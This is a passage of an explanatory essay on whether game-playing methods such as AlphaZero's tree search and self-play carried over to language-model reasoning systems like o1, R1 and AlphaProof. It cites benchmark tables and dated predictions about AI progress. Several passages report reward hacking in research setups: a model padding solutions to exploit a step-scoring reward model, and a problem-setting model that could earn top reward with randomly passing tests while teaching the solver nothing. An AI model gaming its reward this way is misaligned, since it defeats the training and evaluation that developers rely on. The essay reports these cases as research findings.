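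Popular accounts give larger numbers. The introduction to Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a June 2025 interview with Brown, treats it as well understood that one unit of test-time compute is worth 1,000 to 10,000 units of model size. The Hex results are far below that range. The poker results can't establish such a ratio, because the number of groups measures how detailed a strategy is, not the size of a neural network or the compute needed to train one.

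The poker program's method also differs from AlphaZero's. It uses an algorithm designed for hidden information to solve for a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But in both poker and Go, researchers found that a program plays much better if it computes during the game. In February 2023, before he joined OpenAI, Brown said in Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023) that the methods for doing this had always been "relatively domain specific", and that a general one could bring huge gains.

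### What OpenAI has revealed about o1

OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024 as a model that spends longer reasoning before it answers. The company has said that reinforcement learning taught o1 to use its chain of thought, but it has not published the algorithm, so outsiders can't rule out that the finished product uses voting, ranking or tree search.

In his public remarks, Brown emphasizes the long chain of thought. In the 2026 lecture he calls chain of thought "inherently serial" and contrasts it with parallel methods such as voting and best-of-N, which return an answer sooner but use computation less efficiently. In the Latent Space interview he compares reasoning models with AlphaGo. He says both start from human data and then add a large amount of computation at test time, which AlphaGo did "with MCTS". He is comparing the benefit of extra computation and does not claim that the two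 systems use the same procedure.

R1 is better evidence, because DeepSeek published its method. R1-Zero came within two points of o1 on the 2024 AIME using a single chain of thought, so o1 would not have needed tree search to get its score, though it may still have used it.

Brown also thinks the starting model has to be good enough. He doubts that the same approach would have achieved much with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. More thinking also doesn't help with every question. A model that doesn't know someone's date of birth and can't look it up will not find it by reasoning. In chess, by contrast, the current position and the rules contain everything a search needs.

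According to Brown, OpenAI's o1 thought for seconds, o3 for minutes, and the model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad for hours. Scaffolds, programs that call a model repeatedly, now run for days or weeks. A scaffold can reintroduce branching outside the model, as DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus does with its collection of proof sketches. Gemini Deep Think explores several solutions in parallel. These systems combine long chains of thought with other kinds of search, but this does not amount to MCTS.

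### Scoring unfinished reasoning

A tree search over text needs a counterpart to AlphaZero's value network. The usual choice is a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Chen, Wang and colleagues made theirs from ordinary language models by replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs the probability that the latest step is correct.

Training compares p with a label y, which is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, and reduces

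−[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

This loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the model gives a step a 0.9 probability of being correct, the loss is about 0.11 when the step is correct and 2.30 when it is wrong.

Getting the labels is the difficult part, because people write them slowly. The alternative is to have a language model continue from a given step many times and count how often it reaches the correct final answer. In the car problem, perhaps one in eight continuations of "average the two speeds" would end at 40, compared with seven in eight for "find the total time". The 2016 AlphaGo used quick rollouts to judge Go positions in much the same way. To reduce errors, Chen and colleagues kept a label only when several language models agreed on where the solution went wrong.

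DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 but gave up on them for training. The supplement to its *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, lists three problems. Individual steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human ones don't scale. And a model trained against a learned scorer finds ways to exploit it. For example, if the reward were the sum of the step scores, a model could get a higher reward by padding its solution with correct but obvious statements.

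DeepSeek found that its process reward models were good at ranking finished answers and could help guide a search, but in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefit was too small to justify the extra computation. A reward model that can choose well among eight answers may still fail as a training target, because thousands of training updates reinforce answers that it scores too highly.

### Why tree search failed for DeepSeek

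DeepSeek also tried to copy AlphaZero's training loop.

1. It prompted the language model to mark off its reasoning steps with tags, so that a program could treat each step as a move.
2. MCTS, guided by a value model trained beforehand, looked for answers to a collection of questions.
3. DeepSeek trained both the language model and the value model on the questions and the answers that the search had found.
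4. It repeated the process with the improved models.

This is expert iteration with a tree search as the expert. DeepSeek gives two reasons why it did not scale.

The first is the number of possible texts. Go offers at most 362 moves at a turn. A reasoning step of 100 tokens could be written in about 5 × 10⁴⁷ ways, even if only three tokens were plausible at each place. Most of these would be paraphrases, so a program can waste branches on different wordings of the same idea, whereas two different moves in Go always lead to different positions.

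DeepSeek limited the number of continuations from each point in the tree, but the search then got stuck on mediocre solutions. In the car problem, for example, suppose the program allows only three first steps, and the model begins by averaging the speeds five times out of eight. The chance that all three contain this mistake is (5/8)³, or about 24%. In that case, searching deeper won't help unless a later step corrects the error.

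The other reason is the value model, which guides every step of the search. AlphaGo's developers could train theirs to improve gradually, but DeepSeek could not reproduce this with text, partly because a language model can still correct its mistakes later. Errors also compound, because a poor value model leads the search to poor answers, and the next value model then learns from those answers.

DeepSeek says in this account that MCTS can improve answers at test time when it has a pretrained value model, but that using the search to improve the model repeatedly remained unsolved. It adds that its failures don't show that these approaches can't produce good reasoning models. People often cite the account as evidence that MCTS doesn't work for language models, which is a stronger claim than DeepSeek makes. DeepSeek gives no model size, score or computing budget for the experiment, so nobody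 can judge how thoroughly it tested the idea.

Theorem provers had the missing piece, a formal checker. AlphaProof and Meta's HyperTree Proof Search both ran a loop of this kind successfully, with Lean and Metamath checking every step. Both still needed a value estimate to guide the search, but an error in that estimate could only waste time, because the checker kept false proofs out of the training data.

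### When tree search wins

The AAAI study supports using tree search to answer questions, the use that DeepSeek also found workable. Chen and colleagues compared MCTS, beam search, ranking and voting on mathematics problems, including a standard set of 500 from MATH.

When every method generated the same amount of text, MCTS was the most accurate as the budget grew, followed by beam search, ranking and voting. When every method had the same amount of time, ranking led at first, but MCTS later overtook it. Ranking can generate all its solutions at once, while a tree search needs scores to determine where to continue.

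The equal-time test is fairer, because a limit on generated text may not count the work of the scorer, which a tree search uses at every step. Chen and colleagues show the results only as curves, without stating the size of the gaps. They also leave out the most important comparison, with a reasoning model that uses the same budget for a longer chain of thought. The study shows that tree search can make better use of a scorer than ranking does when there is plenty of time, but not that a developer who already has a reasoning model should add tree search to it.

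Their version of MCTS is also older than AlphaGo's. It selects steps by the formula

Q + c · √( ln(parent visits) / N )

in which Q and N mean the same as in AlphaZero's formula but P, the policy network's probability, doesn't appear. The language model influences the search only through the steps it proposes. This is direct reuse of a method that AlphaGo made famous, but without the change that connected that method to a policy network.

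Which of two methods performs better can depend on the compute budget, as it did here with ranking and MCTS. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the ICML conference in 2026, Brown argued that a single benchmark score doesn't show how much computation a model used, and that evaluations should plot performance against compute.

### Search outside and inside the model

DeepMind's *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) compares external search, which a separate program runs, with internal search, which the model writes out as text. The comparison uses board games, where scoring is easier than in ordinary text.

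A network with 2.7 billion parameters, built like a language model, was trained only on written records of chess, Chess960 (chess with a shuffled starting position), Connect Four and Hex. Given a position, it lists the legal moves and the chance of winning after each one. It can also write out the board that results from a move. The network learned its chess evaluations from Stockfish, a conventional engine, not from self-play.

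The external search used AlphaZero-style MCTS. In chess, the network also replaced the simulator, as in MuZero, but it produced a readable board instead of a hidden state. The network was reliable enough for this, writing the correct next board 99.6% of the time even on randomly generated positions unlike any in normal play.

| Simulations per move | Estimated chess Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 2923 |
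| 100 | 2988 |
| 500 | 3131 |
| 1,000 | 3157 |
| 2,000 | 3209 |

This is the clearest case of a language-model-style network searching as AlphaZero does, and it worked. But the players in the table used different amounts of computation. A search with 2,000 simulations calls the network about 2,000 times, while the version without search calls it once. The ratings are also rough, because Schultz and colleagues calibrated them to fast games that the searching versions would have been too slow to play.

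A smaller network in the same study, with 1 billion parameters, scored 2820, compared with 2875 for the larger one under the same simplified way of choosing moves. The larger network also trained for longer, so it used roughly four times as much training computation. The extra computation gained 55 points, nearly as many as the first 100 simulations did, without multiplying the computation for every move by 100. As in Hex, search and training could partly substitute for each other.

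For the internal search, Schultz and colleagues trained the network to write out search trees as text. The trees follow minimax, which chooses the move whose strongest reply does the least damage, and use evaluations from Stockfish. At test time the network receives a position and the desired tree size, then writes the candidate moves, the replies, their values and its final choice in one continuous text.

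The model learned the procedure well, producing a tree of the requested shape for 99.6% of 5,980 sampled positions. It played better when it could write larger trees. In one example, it initially rated a move to d6 highest, but after writing out the replies it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

The trees were small, however. The largest in the tests had four moves from each position and went two levels deep, for 20 positions beyond the starting one, compared with up to 2,000 in the external search. The researchers had to leave their largest trees out of the training data because, written as text, they did not fit in the network's context, the amount of text it can handle at once.

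### Is a chain of thought a search that the network has absorbed?

DeepSeek says its training encourages "in-context search abilities". Some researchers go further and say that a reasoning model has absorbed its search into the network, which could mean two different things.

It could mean that the network has absorbed the results of searching. AlphaZero does this when it trains its policy network on the share of search visits each move received, which is why MuZero's policy network could play Atari well with little search. Something similar happens in reasoning models. In the tests by Yue and colleagues, reinforcement learning led models to give answers on the first attempt that had previously taken many samples. In that sense the network absorbed some of the benefit of sampling and checking, although no search tree was involved.

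It could also mean that the network has learned to search in its own text. DeepMind's internal search shows that this is possible, since the network can write out a tree, compare the branches and revise its choice. The researchers gave that network worked examples of the procedure, whereas R1-Zero developed such habits without being shown how to search, because they led to more correct answers.

R1-Zero's chain of thought has some parts of a search, including alternatives, checks and returns to an earlier point. It has no visit counts, no separate value network and no rule for how much effort to spend on each alternative. It may give up a good idea too early or repeat a bad one. However, it keeps the whole of a failed attempt in the model's context, whereas AlphaZero's search (MCTS) keeps only a number when it leaves a branch. The model can therefore use the reason for the failure when it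 chooses what to try next.

So a long chain of thought shares at most a general principle with AlphaZero, since the idea of trying alternatives and backtracking is far older than either. The closest similarity is that both can improve on a first guess by using more computation. Scoring the alternatives is still the unsolved part. Schultz and colleagues could take a scorer from Stockfish, but they leave open how to build a good value function for general conversation.

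## Has self-play carried over to language models?

Self-play has carried over to language models only in part. Researchers have trained models on problems the models set for themselves and on text games they play against themselves. Both methods raise test scores, but most published experiments use small models, and in some experiments the scores begin to fall after a few rounds.

### What a two-player game provides

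In zero-sum games such as chess and Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a program that plays a copy of itself always has an opponent of about its own strength. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured this with a language model learning simple text games. Trained by self-play, the model won 51% to 52% of games against a copy saved 16 updates earlier, both early and late in training. A model trained against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, won none of its games early on and 62.5% near the end. At first this model had no wins to learn from, and later it could improve its score by exploiting that one opponent's habits.

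The rules also determine who won, so the program can't raise its score by fooling a judge. And the goal of training matches the goal of the game. Every game of this kind has a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, it is to pick each option at random with equal probability, which breaks even on average against anyone. Self-play pushes a program towards such a strategy, because a copy that finds a weakness wins, and training then reduces the weakness. Progress may not be direct, since two learners can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back. But Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) expect long self-play to reach superhuman strength in Go and chess, given enough computing and a large enough network (*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*).

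When the task is to answer a customer who wants a refund, a second copy of the model has no obvious role, because the customer isn't trying to beat the model. No rule decides which of two replies is better, and a model trained with a learned judge can learn to exploit the judge's flaws. Doing well with a copy also doesn't guarantee doing well with people. Wei and colleagues illustrate this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. In theory the second player should accept any positive offer, so two programs that learned only from each other might settle on a 99-to-1 split, which many people would refuse as unfair.

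Researchers have tried two main substitutes. In one, a model sets itself problems of suitable difficulty, much as AlphaProof generates variants of a hard theorem. In the other, the model plays real zero-sum games, and researchers hope the skills it learns will help with other tasks.

### A model that sets its own problems

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one language model both set and solved small programming puzzles, each made up of a program, an input and an output.

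1. As setter, the model sees a few earlier puzzles and writes a different program with an input.
2. Python runs the program. The system rejects it if it crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise, the output completes the puzzle.
3. As solver, the model receives the puzzle with one part missing. If the program doubles a number and adds 1, the model might have to predict the output for 3, find an input that gives 7, or write the program from examples.
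4. Python checks the answers. A correct answer earns the solver 1, and the setter's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds.
5. Training updates the model on both roles.

In *Absolute Zero*, the setter's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the measured success rate. Wei and colleagues adapted the *Absolute Zero* formula for software bugs and added penalties. The table shows the setter's reward under each formula.

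| Solver's success rate | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Self-play SWE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | −0.80 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.62 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | −0.80 |

Only R-Zero rewards the setter most for problems of medium difficulty. The other two give the highest rewards for problems the solver rarely gets right, which is risky for the setter. If the solver has a one in eight chance of fixing a bug on each attempt, it still has a 34% chance of failing all eight attempts, and the setter then receives the penalty. Wei and colleagues calculate that their setter does best with bugs the solver fixes around 20% of the time.

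Zhao and colleagues report that their best model with 7 billion parameters scored 1.8 points higher, on the average of coding and mathematics, than the best comparable model trained on human-curated problems. The models in that comparison did not all have the same starting model, so the next table compares models that did.

| Starting model | Reinforcement learning on | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
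|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Nothing | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| | 57,000 curated maths problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| | Its own puzzles | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Nothing | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| | 22,000 curated coding problems | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| | Its own puzzles | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Nothing | 28.5 | 3.4 | 16.0 |
| | Curated maths problems | 33.7 | 7.2 | 20.5 |
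| | Its own puzzles | 31.6 | 6.8 | 19.2 |

Curated problems gave better results for two of the three starting models. The puzzles worked best for the model that already specialised in code. Its mathematics score rose by 15 points, although it had practised only on programs. As with training like R1-Zero's, part of that rise may come from ability the model already had.

The "zero" in the title refers to the reinforcement learning, for which the researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. The models had already learned from human text and code in pretraining. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters were still improving on puzzle-like tests after 200 updates, while one with 3 billion levelled off.

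About four-fifths of Qwen2.5-7B's improvement didn't depend on teaching the model to set better puzzles. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and prompted the model for new puzzles, its average score was 45.4, compared with 46.8 when they also rewarded the setter.

### When a vote replaces the checker

R-Zero applies the idea to mathematics questions, without Python or any other outside check. Huang and colleagues start with two copies of a model, a setter that writes questions and a solver that answers them. They first train the setter for five updates while the solver stays fixed. The setter then writes 8,000 questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The system treats the most common answer as correct and keeps a question if three to seven of the ten answers match it. It trains the solver on these questions for 15 updates, then starts the next round.

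The success rate in R-Zero's formula therefore measures agreement with the majority. It can't be zero, because at least one answer always matches, and it can be high even when the majority is wrong. In the earlier question about a car that drives out at 30 km/h and back at 60, if six answers are 45 and four are the correct 40, the official answer becomes 45. The question passes the filter, the setter receives a reward of 0.8, and training makes the solver less likely to answer 40.

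Even so, the method worked for a while. The table shows average scores for Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, on seven mathematics tests and three general ones.

| Reinforcement learning on | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.6 | 26.3 |
| Its own questions | 49.9 | 31.2 |
| Human-labelled questions | 50.6 | 32.1 |
| Both | 51.0 | 33.1 |

The model's own questions were almost as useful as human-labelled ones. (The abstract gives the gain in mathematics as 6.5 points instead of 7.4.) Training on the model's questions first and human-labelled questions afterwards worked better than mixing the two, and beat training on human-labelled questions alone by 2.35 points. But the gains were uneven, and the score on the 2025 AIME, one of the hardest tests, fell from 10.3% to 9.6%.

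The improvement lasted three rounds. Huang and colleagues also tried having one model play both roles, as in Absolute Zero, but its performance peaked after the first round. They used Gemini to estimate how many of the official answers were correct.

| Round | Mathematics, two models | Correct answers | Mathematics, one model | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
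| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

As the questions became harder, the majority answer was wrong more often, but these errors can't fully explain the decline. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to get worse when about 71% of its official answers were still correct, while the 4-billion model kept improving until fewer than half were. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on its own output may also lose variety and amplify its biases. All the models in their tests eventually declined, though the larger ones did so later.

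### Breaking and repairing software

The strongest published case for self-play comes from software. Wei and colleagues, most of them at Meta, presented their system at ICML 2026. They started with Meta's 32-billion-parameter Code World Model as it was before reinforcement learning, and gave it real software projects without bug reports or instructions for running the tests.

1. As setter, the model explores a project and works out how to test it. It then creates a bug by deleting code or undoing an earlier change.
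2. It removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the bug.
3. A program checks that tests which used to pass now fail, and that every changed file contributes to the bug.
4. As solver, the model receives the broken project. The missing tests serve as a description of what the code should do. The system erases the project's history so the solver can't look up the original code.
5. The original tests decide whether the repair works. A failed repair can become a new, more complicated bug for another attempt.

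Over 150 updates, the self-play model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks of real software problems. It stayed ahead of a model that trained on the same projects with human-written issue descriptions and tests. Both benchmarks describe problems in ordinary English, which the self-play model had not practised with, so the comparison may have favoured the other model. The measurement error on SWE-bench Verified is about two points.

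The self-play model still depended on people, who had written the projects, their tests and the earlier changes that the model undid. Wei and colleagues consider this human work essential. They argue that someone who could learn only by running Python might master the language but would never discover what real software projects contain.

Wei and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately. Training only on repairs, with a fixed collection of bugs from earlier self-play, worked less well than creating new bugs during training. Training only the setter made the model worse. When simply asked to add bugs, the setter made trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and the solver learned less from them. Rewarding the setter according to the solver's success rate made almost no difference compared with rewarding any valid bug. They suspect that a single noisy number gives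 the setter too little information about what makes a bug hard.

*SWE-growth* (2026) adds a teacher model that also attempts the repairs, which helps identify bugs that the student finds difficult but could learn to fix. In one project, training the setter raised the teacher's success from one attempt in four to four in four, while the student stayed at two in four. After two rounds, the student solved 32.0% of SWE-Bench Pro, 2.8 percentage points more than with self-play alone. Like the teacher in the experiments by Cai and colleagues, this one supplies knowledge from outside the loop, so the extra gain isn't evidence for self-play itself.

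*Dr. Zero* (2026) uses the same arrangement for models that answer questions by searching. It needs no human-written questions, but the setter and solver depend on a search environment for their facts.

### How a setter can succeed without teaching anything

In Go, a program that plays badly eventually loses to a copy that exploits its mistakes. When a language model sets problems for a solver, nothing corrects the setter in this way. Wei and colleagues show that a sufficiently clever setter could earn the highest reward while the solver learned nothing, by writing a test that passes at random 20% of the time. If the system banned random tests, the setter could make the result depend on an arbitrary calculation from the text of the solver's code, which would be just as unpredictable.

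A setter with fewer options could still concentrate on one kind of difficulty. If the solver is weak at long multiplication, the setter can add digits whenever the solver improves. This keeps the success rate at the best level for the setter, but the solver practises nothing else. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend drawing problems from a wide range of real material and stopping self-play before the setter finds these strategies. AlphaZero's designers had no comparable reason to limit practice, because their only aim was to make it harder to beat.

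The published experiments show a milder form of this problem. R-Zero penalises questions that resemble others in the same batch, and removing the penalty lowered the mathematics average from 49.1 to 45.8. But the penalty compares only the wording of questions within a batch. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that R-Zero's setter stagnates early, around the time the solver stops improving, and that standard diversity measures do not detect it. Restricting the setter's vocabulary kept its questions varied throughout training. *R-Diverse* (2026) also identifies a false appearance of diversity as a major cause of collapse, and measures variety by the skills the questions involve.

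*Survive or Collapse* (2026) argues that deciding which problems enter the training set matters more than how the model is rewarded. In its experiments, a strict filter kept training stable under every reward tested, even when the solver was rewarded only for agreeing with itself. Without the filter, none of the rewards prevented collapse. Giving the problem setter access to correct answers could speed up the collapse if the solver still learned from its own majority vote, because clean problems made it easier for the solver to settle on answers that were consistent but wrong.

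This fits the other results. Absolute Zero and the software system both run code to reject invalid problems, and both gained little from rewarding the setter for harder problems. R-Zero can filter questions only by how well the solver's answers agree with each other. This removes many unclear questions but keeps those where most of the answers share the same mistake.

### Learning to reason from simple games

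Liu and colleagues also trained a model on zero-sum games, but their aim was to improve it at other tasks. The model played tic-tac-toe, a negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which uses three cards and a single round of betting. It wrote out its reasoning before each move and received a reward only at the end of each game. The researchers then tested it on mathematics, science and general knowledge, none of which it had practised during this stage of training.

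For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. The table shows average scores on eight tests.

| Starting model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

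The first three are base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, and they gained 8 to 10 points. The other two had already been trained further and gained only 1 or 2 points. Games may therefore mostly teach a base model to use abilities it already has. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4, nearly as high as training on all three games, so adding the other two games helped little on these tests.

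The results depended on the opponent. Training against random moves failed, and the gains from training against fixed language models levelled off. Liu and colleagues found the same habits in the games and in the mathematics. For example, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of late games and 71% of late maths solutions. However, another language model classified these habits, and the figures don't prove that they came from the games. The main comparison also leaves out ordinary reinforcement learning on human-written maths problems, so it doesn't show whether games are a better use of the same computing.

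Self-play on games could fail too. One model plays both seats, and one seat may have an advantage. Liu and colleagues therefore take each result and subtract the average for that game and seat. If the first player averages +0.3 at tic-tac-toe, a win from that seat counts as +0.7, while a win from the second seat counts as +1.3. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped reasoning. Its text before each move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its score on general reasoning fell from 44% to 40%. With the correction, the model kept reasoning and improved over the 400 training updates.

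### Use in leading models

None of these experiments trained a leading model. Even the 32-billion-parameter model in the software study is about a twentieth the size of R1. Wei and colleagues say that recent open models trained for software work, including DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2, rely heavily on tasks and tests that people wrote or selected. Developers of the leading closed models haven't fully published their training methods, so outsiders can't tell whether they used self-play.

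## Was the transfer predicted, and did the game systems cause it?

A dated prediction is better evidence that the game programs foreshadowed later AI than a similarity noticed afterward, because the prediction could have turned out wrong. Similarities between AlphaZero and a later system are easy to find once both exist. Predictions from 2016 to 2023 were generally more accurate about what AI would achieve than about which methods would achieve it.

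### DeepMind's predictions after AlphaGo

The earliest prediction is Hassabis's remark to Silver about protein folding in Seoul in 2016, which Fortune (2020) recounted just after AlphaFold 2 succeeded. Hassabis was right about the problem but did not name a method.

DeepMind was more specific in October 2017, when Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* that if similar techniques could be applied to protein folding, energy use or the search for new materials, the resulting breakthroughs could benefit society. Because of the "if", this can't strictly turn out false. Nextgov's *DeepMind Has a Bigger Plan for Its Newest Go-Playing AI* (2017) reports a stronger claim by Hassabis, that learning from a blank slate was crucial to using the method beyond Go.

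For protein folding, the technique turned out to be supervised learning on laboratory data. The claim that systems could learn from a blank slate held up better on narrow problems with exact rules, where AlphaTensor and AlphaDev both learned without human examples. But AlphaProof, R1 and Gemini, which handle a much wider range of problems, all start from human text.

### Marcus on what DeepMind had built in

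Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, objected to the phrase "blank slate" within months. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, describes the abilities of a person or a program as

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

where a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing things, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. In a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be very small.

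AlphaGo Zero started with a lot of built-in structure. Its programmers supplied the rules, the tree search and convolutional layers, which let a network recognise a pattern wherever it appears. People also chose to use the board's symmetries in Go but not in chess.

Marcus expected this machinery to work well for two-player games with no chance or hidden information, and less well the more a problem differed from such games. That was a good forecast. AlphaTensor needed four main additions to AlphaZero, AlphaProof needed a language model and a new way to evaluate moves that create several goals, and self-play has been hardest to reproduce where there is no opponent.

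Some of his narrower doubts did not last. He thought a single system for both Atari and board games would probably need more built-in machinery than either of DeepMind's existing programs, and he pointed out that AlphaZero couldn't learn the rules of a new game. In 2019, MuZero played both kinds of game with one design, and its search used a learned model instead of the rules. However, it kept the built-in tree search.

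Marcus's proposed solution has held up less well than his criticism. He suggested that different tasks would need their own built-in structures, such as operations on grammatical trees for language. Language models instead learned to write grammatically from huge amounts of text, using the transformer, a type of network that also works for sound and images. Marcus had acknowledged that this was the weaker part of his argument.

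### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same programs. In *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), he argues that AI research has repeatedly followed the same pattern. Researchers try to build their own knowledge into their programs, which helps at first, but progress then levels off and the breakthrough eventually comes from a rival approach that uses far more computation. He attributes this pattern to the falling cost of computation, and names search and learning as the two methods that can keep using more of it.

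His examples are Go, speech recognition, computer vision and chess, where deep search beat the world champion in 1997. The game programs are only part of the evidence, since speech and vision researchers reached similar results without them.

"Search and learning" is such a broad prediction that almost every later system fits it. Two cases test it more sharply, with mixed results. The flip-graph programs that overtook AlphaTensor are simple, very fast searches, as Sutton would expect, but they depend on algebra worked out by people. Language models also improved greatly with more computation and little hand-built structure. But Sutton ends his essay by asking for agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and language models start by learning from human writing.

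Sutton doesn't think language models fully confirm the essay. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he thinks they represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

### Three predictions from 2023

By 2023, large language models existed, so predictions could be more specific. Noam Brown had already built his poker programs and helped build Cicero, which played Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. Cicero used a separate planning system to steer what its language model wrote to other players. In February, Brown told Imbue that developers were making language models larger and training them for longer, while the computation behind each answer stayed fixed.

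OpenAI announced o1 nineteen months later. Brown's prediction is the most impressive by a well-known researcher, because he had identified the gap and called for a general way to close it. But he was wrong about the timing. He told Latent Space that he had expected the problem to take a long time to solve, while Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, thought it might not be so hard.

In the same year, Hassabis said that Gemini would combine "some of the strengths of AlphaGo-type systems" with the abilities of large language models. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder shares details on Gemini, Google's next-gen response to GPT-4* names reinforcement learning and tree search as the techniques. Hassabis ran the company that was building Gemini, so this was closer to a plan than a forecast. DeepMind has since confirmed that Gemini uses reinforcement learning, but has published nothing showing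 that it uses tree search. In his 2026 anniversary post, Hassabis still says that combining Gemini with AlphaGo's search and planning "will prove to be critical".

The prediction that most closely matched a later system came from an outsider, a forum user who recalled betting $500 at even odds, in early 2023, that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2026. The user reasoned that AlphaZero's method lacked only a suitable policy network for mathematics, and that language models had become good enough to provide one. That is a fair description of AlphaProof. The best-known gold-medal results of 2025 came from models that wrote in ordinary language, but Aristotle reached the same level with tree search. The user's account calls for some caution because it was given later, when the bet already looked likely to succeed, and people tend to recall their successful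 bets more readily than their failures.

The predictions from 2016 to 2019 all missed pretraining on human text, which became the starting point for AlphaProof and for every reasoning model.

### People who moved from games to reasoning

A correct prediction doesn't show that the game programs caused what followed. Shared staff are better evidence, because they show how an idea could have passed from one project to another. A reader can trace several of these people using the reference list in Silver and Sutton (2025), *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, and the accounts of o1 and AlphaProof.

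| Researcher | Work on games and similar tasks | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| David Silver | AlphaGo, AlphaZero, MuZero | AlphaProof |
| Julian Schrittwieser | AlphaGo, AlphaZero, MuZero | AlphaProof |
| Thomas Hubert | AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero, MuZero | AlphaProof |
| Aja Huang | AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero | AlphaProof |
| Ilya Sutskever | AlphaGo, OpenAI's Dota 2 program | Argued for reasoning models at OpenAI |
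| Jerry Tworek | A robot hand that solved Rubik's cube | OpenAI's reasoning models |
| Noam Brown | Poker, Diplomacy | o1 |

Several of the DeepMind researchers who developed AlphaZero and MuZero later worked on AlphaProof and reused the algorithm there. AlphaProof would very likely have looked different without those earlier programs. The same is true of AlphaTensor and AlphaDev.

As far as anyone outside the company knows, the OpenAI researchers did not bring tree search with them from their work on games, so their influence is harder to measure. Brown's account gives evidence both for and against it. His work on poker had convinced him before he arrived that extra computation during play helped a great deal. But he says that many of his colleagues became interested in reasoning because they expected to run out of training text before they ran out of computing power, and wanted models that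 learned more from the same data. OpenAI might well have developed reasoning models for that reason alone.

Brown also recalls a researcher who left OpenAI before o1's release and thought its developers were exaggerating its importance. If the value of the work wasn't obvious even to insiders, someone with experience of games may have helped it get the attention it needed. The Latent Space hosts mention Sutskever's 2021 project GPT-Zero, which reportedly explored test-time compute. The name suggests a link to AlphaZero, but the hosts call the story unconfirmed.

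Citing a game system is weaker evidence of its influence than having researchers who worked on it, because a paper may cite the system for a method that didn't work. DeepSeek's paper on R1, for example, names AlphaGo and AlphaZero as the inspiration for a tree search that failed. The method that succeeded came from policy gradients.

### What the game systems did not cause

AlphaGo popularised many of these ideas, but it inherited some of them, and others have separate origins. Anthony, Tian and Barber developed expert iteration independently of DeepMind, and R1's training draws mainly on PPO and STaR. Silver and Sutton themselves trace self-play to a 1994 backgammon program and planning with a learned model to Sutton's work in 1990.

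Pretraining is a more serious obstacle to the causal claim. Brown's comparison of pretraining with AlphaGo's use of human games is fair about the order of training, but those games taught AlphaGo only about Go, while pretraining gives a language model some competence at almost any task that people write about. DeepMind later presented the removal of human games as the step that would make its method more general, whereas language models became general by training on human writing.

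Silver and Sutton largely concede this, and the concession carries weight because Silver led the AlphaGo project. They write that agents like AlphaZero "did not leap the gap" between simulations with precisely defined rewards and open-ended problems in the real world. Human data provided the breadth that those agents lacked, and many researchers gave up learning from experience and used human data instead.

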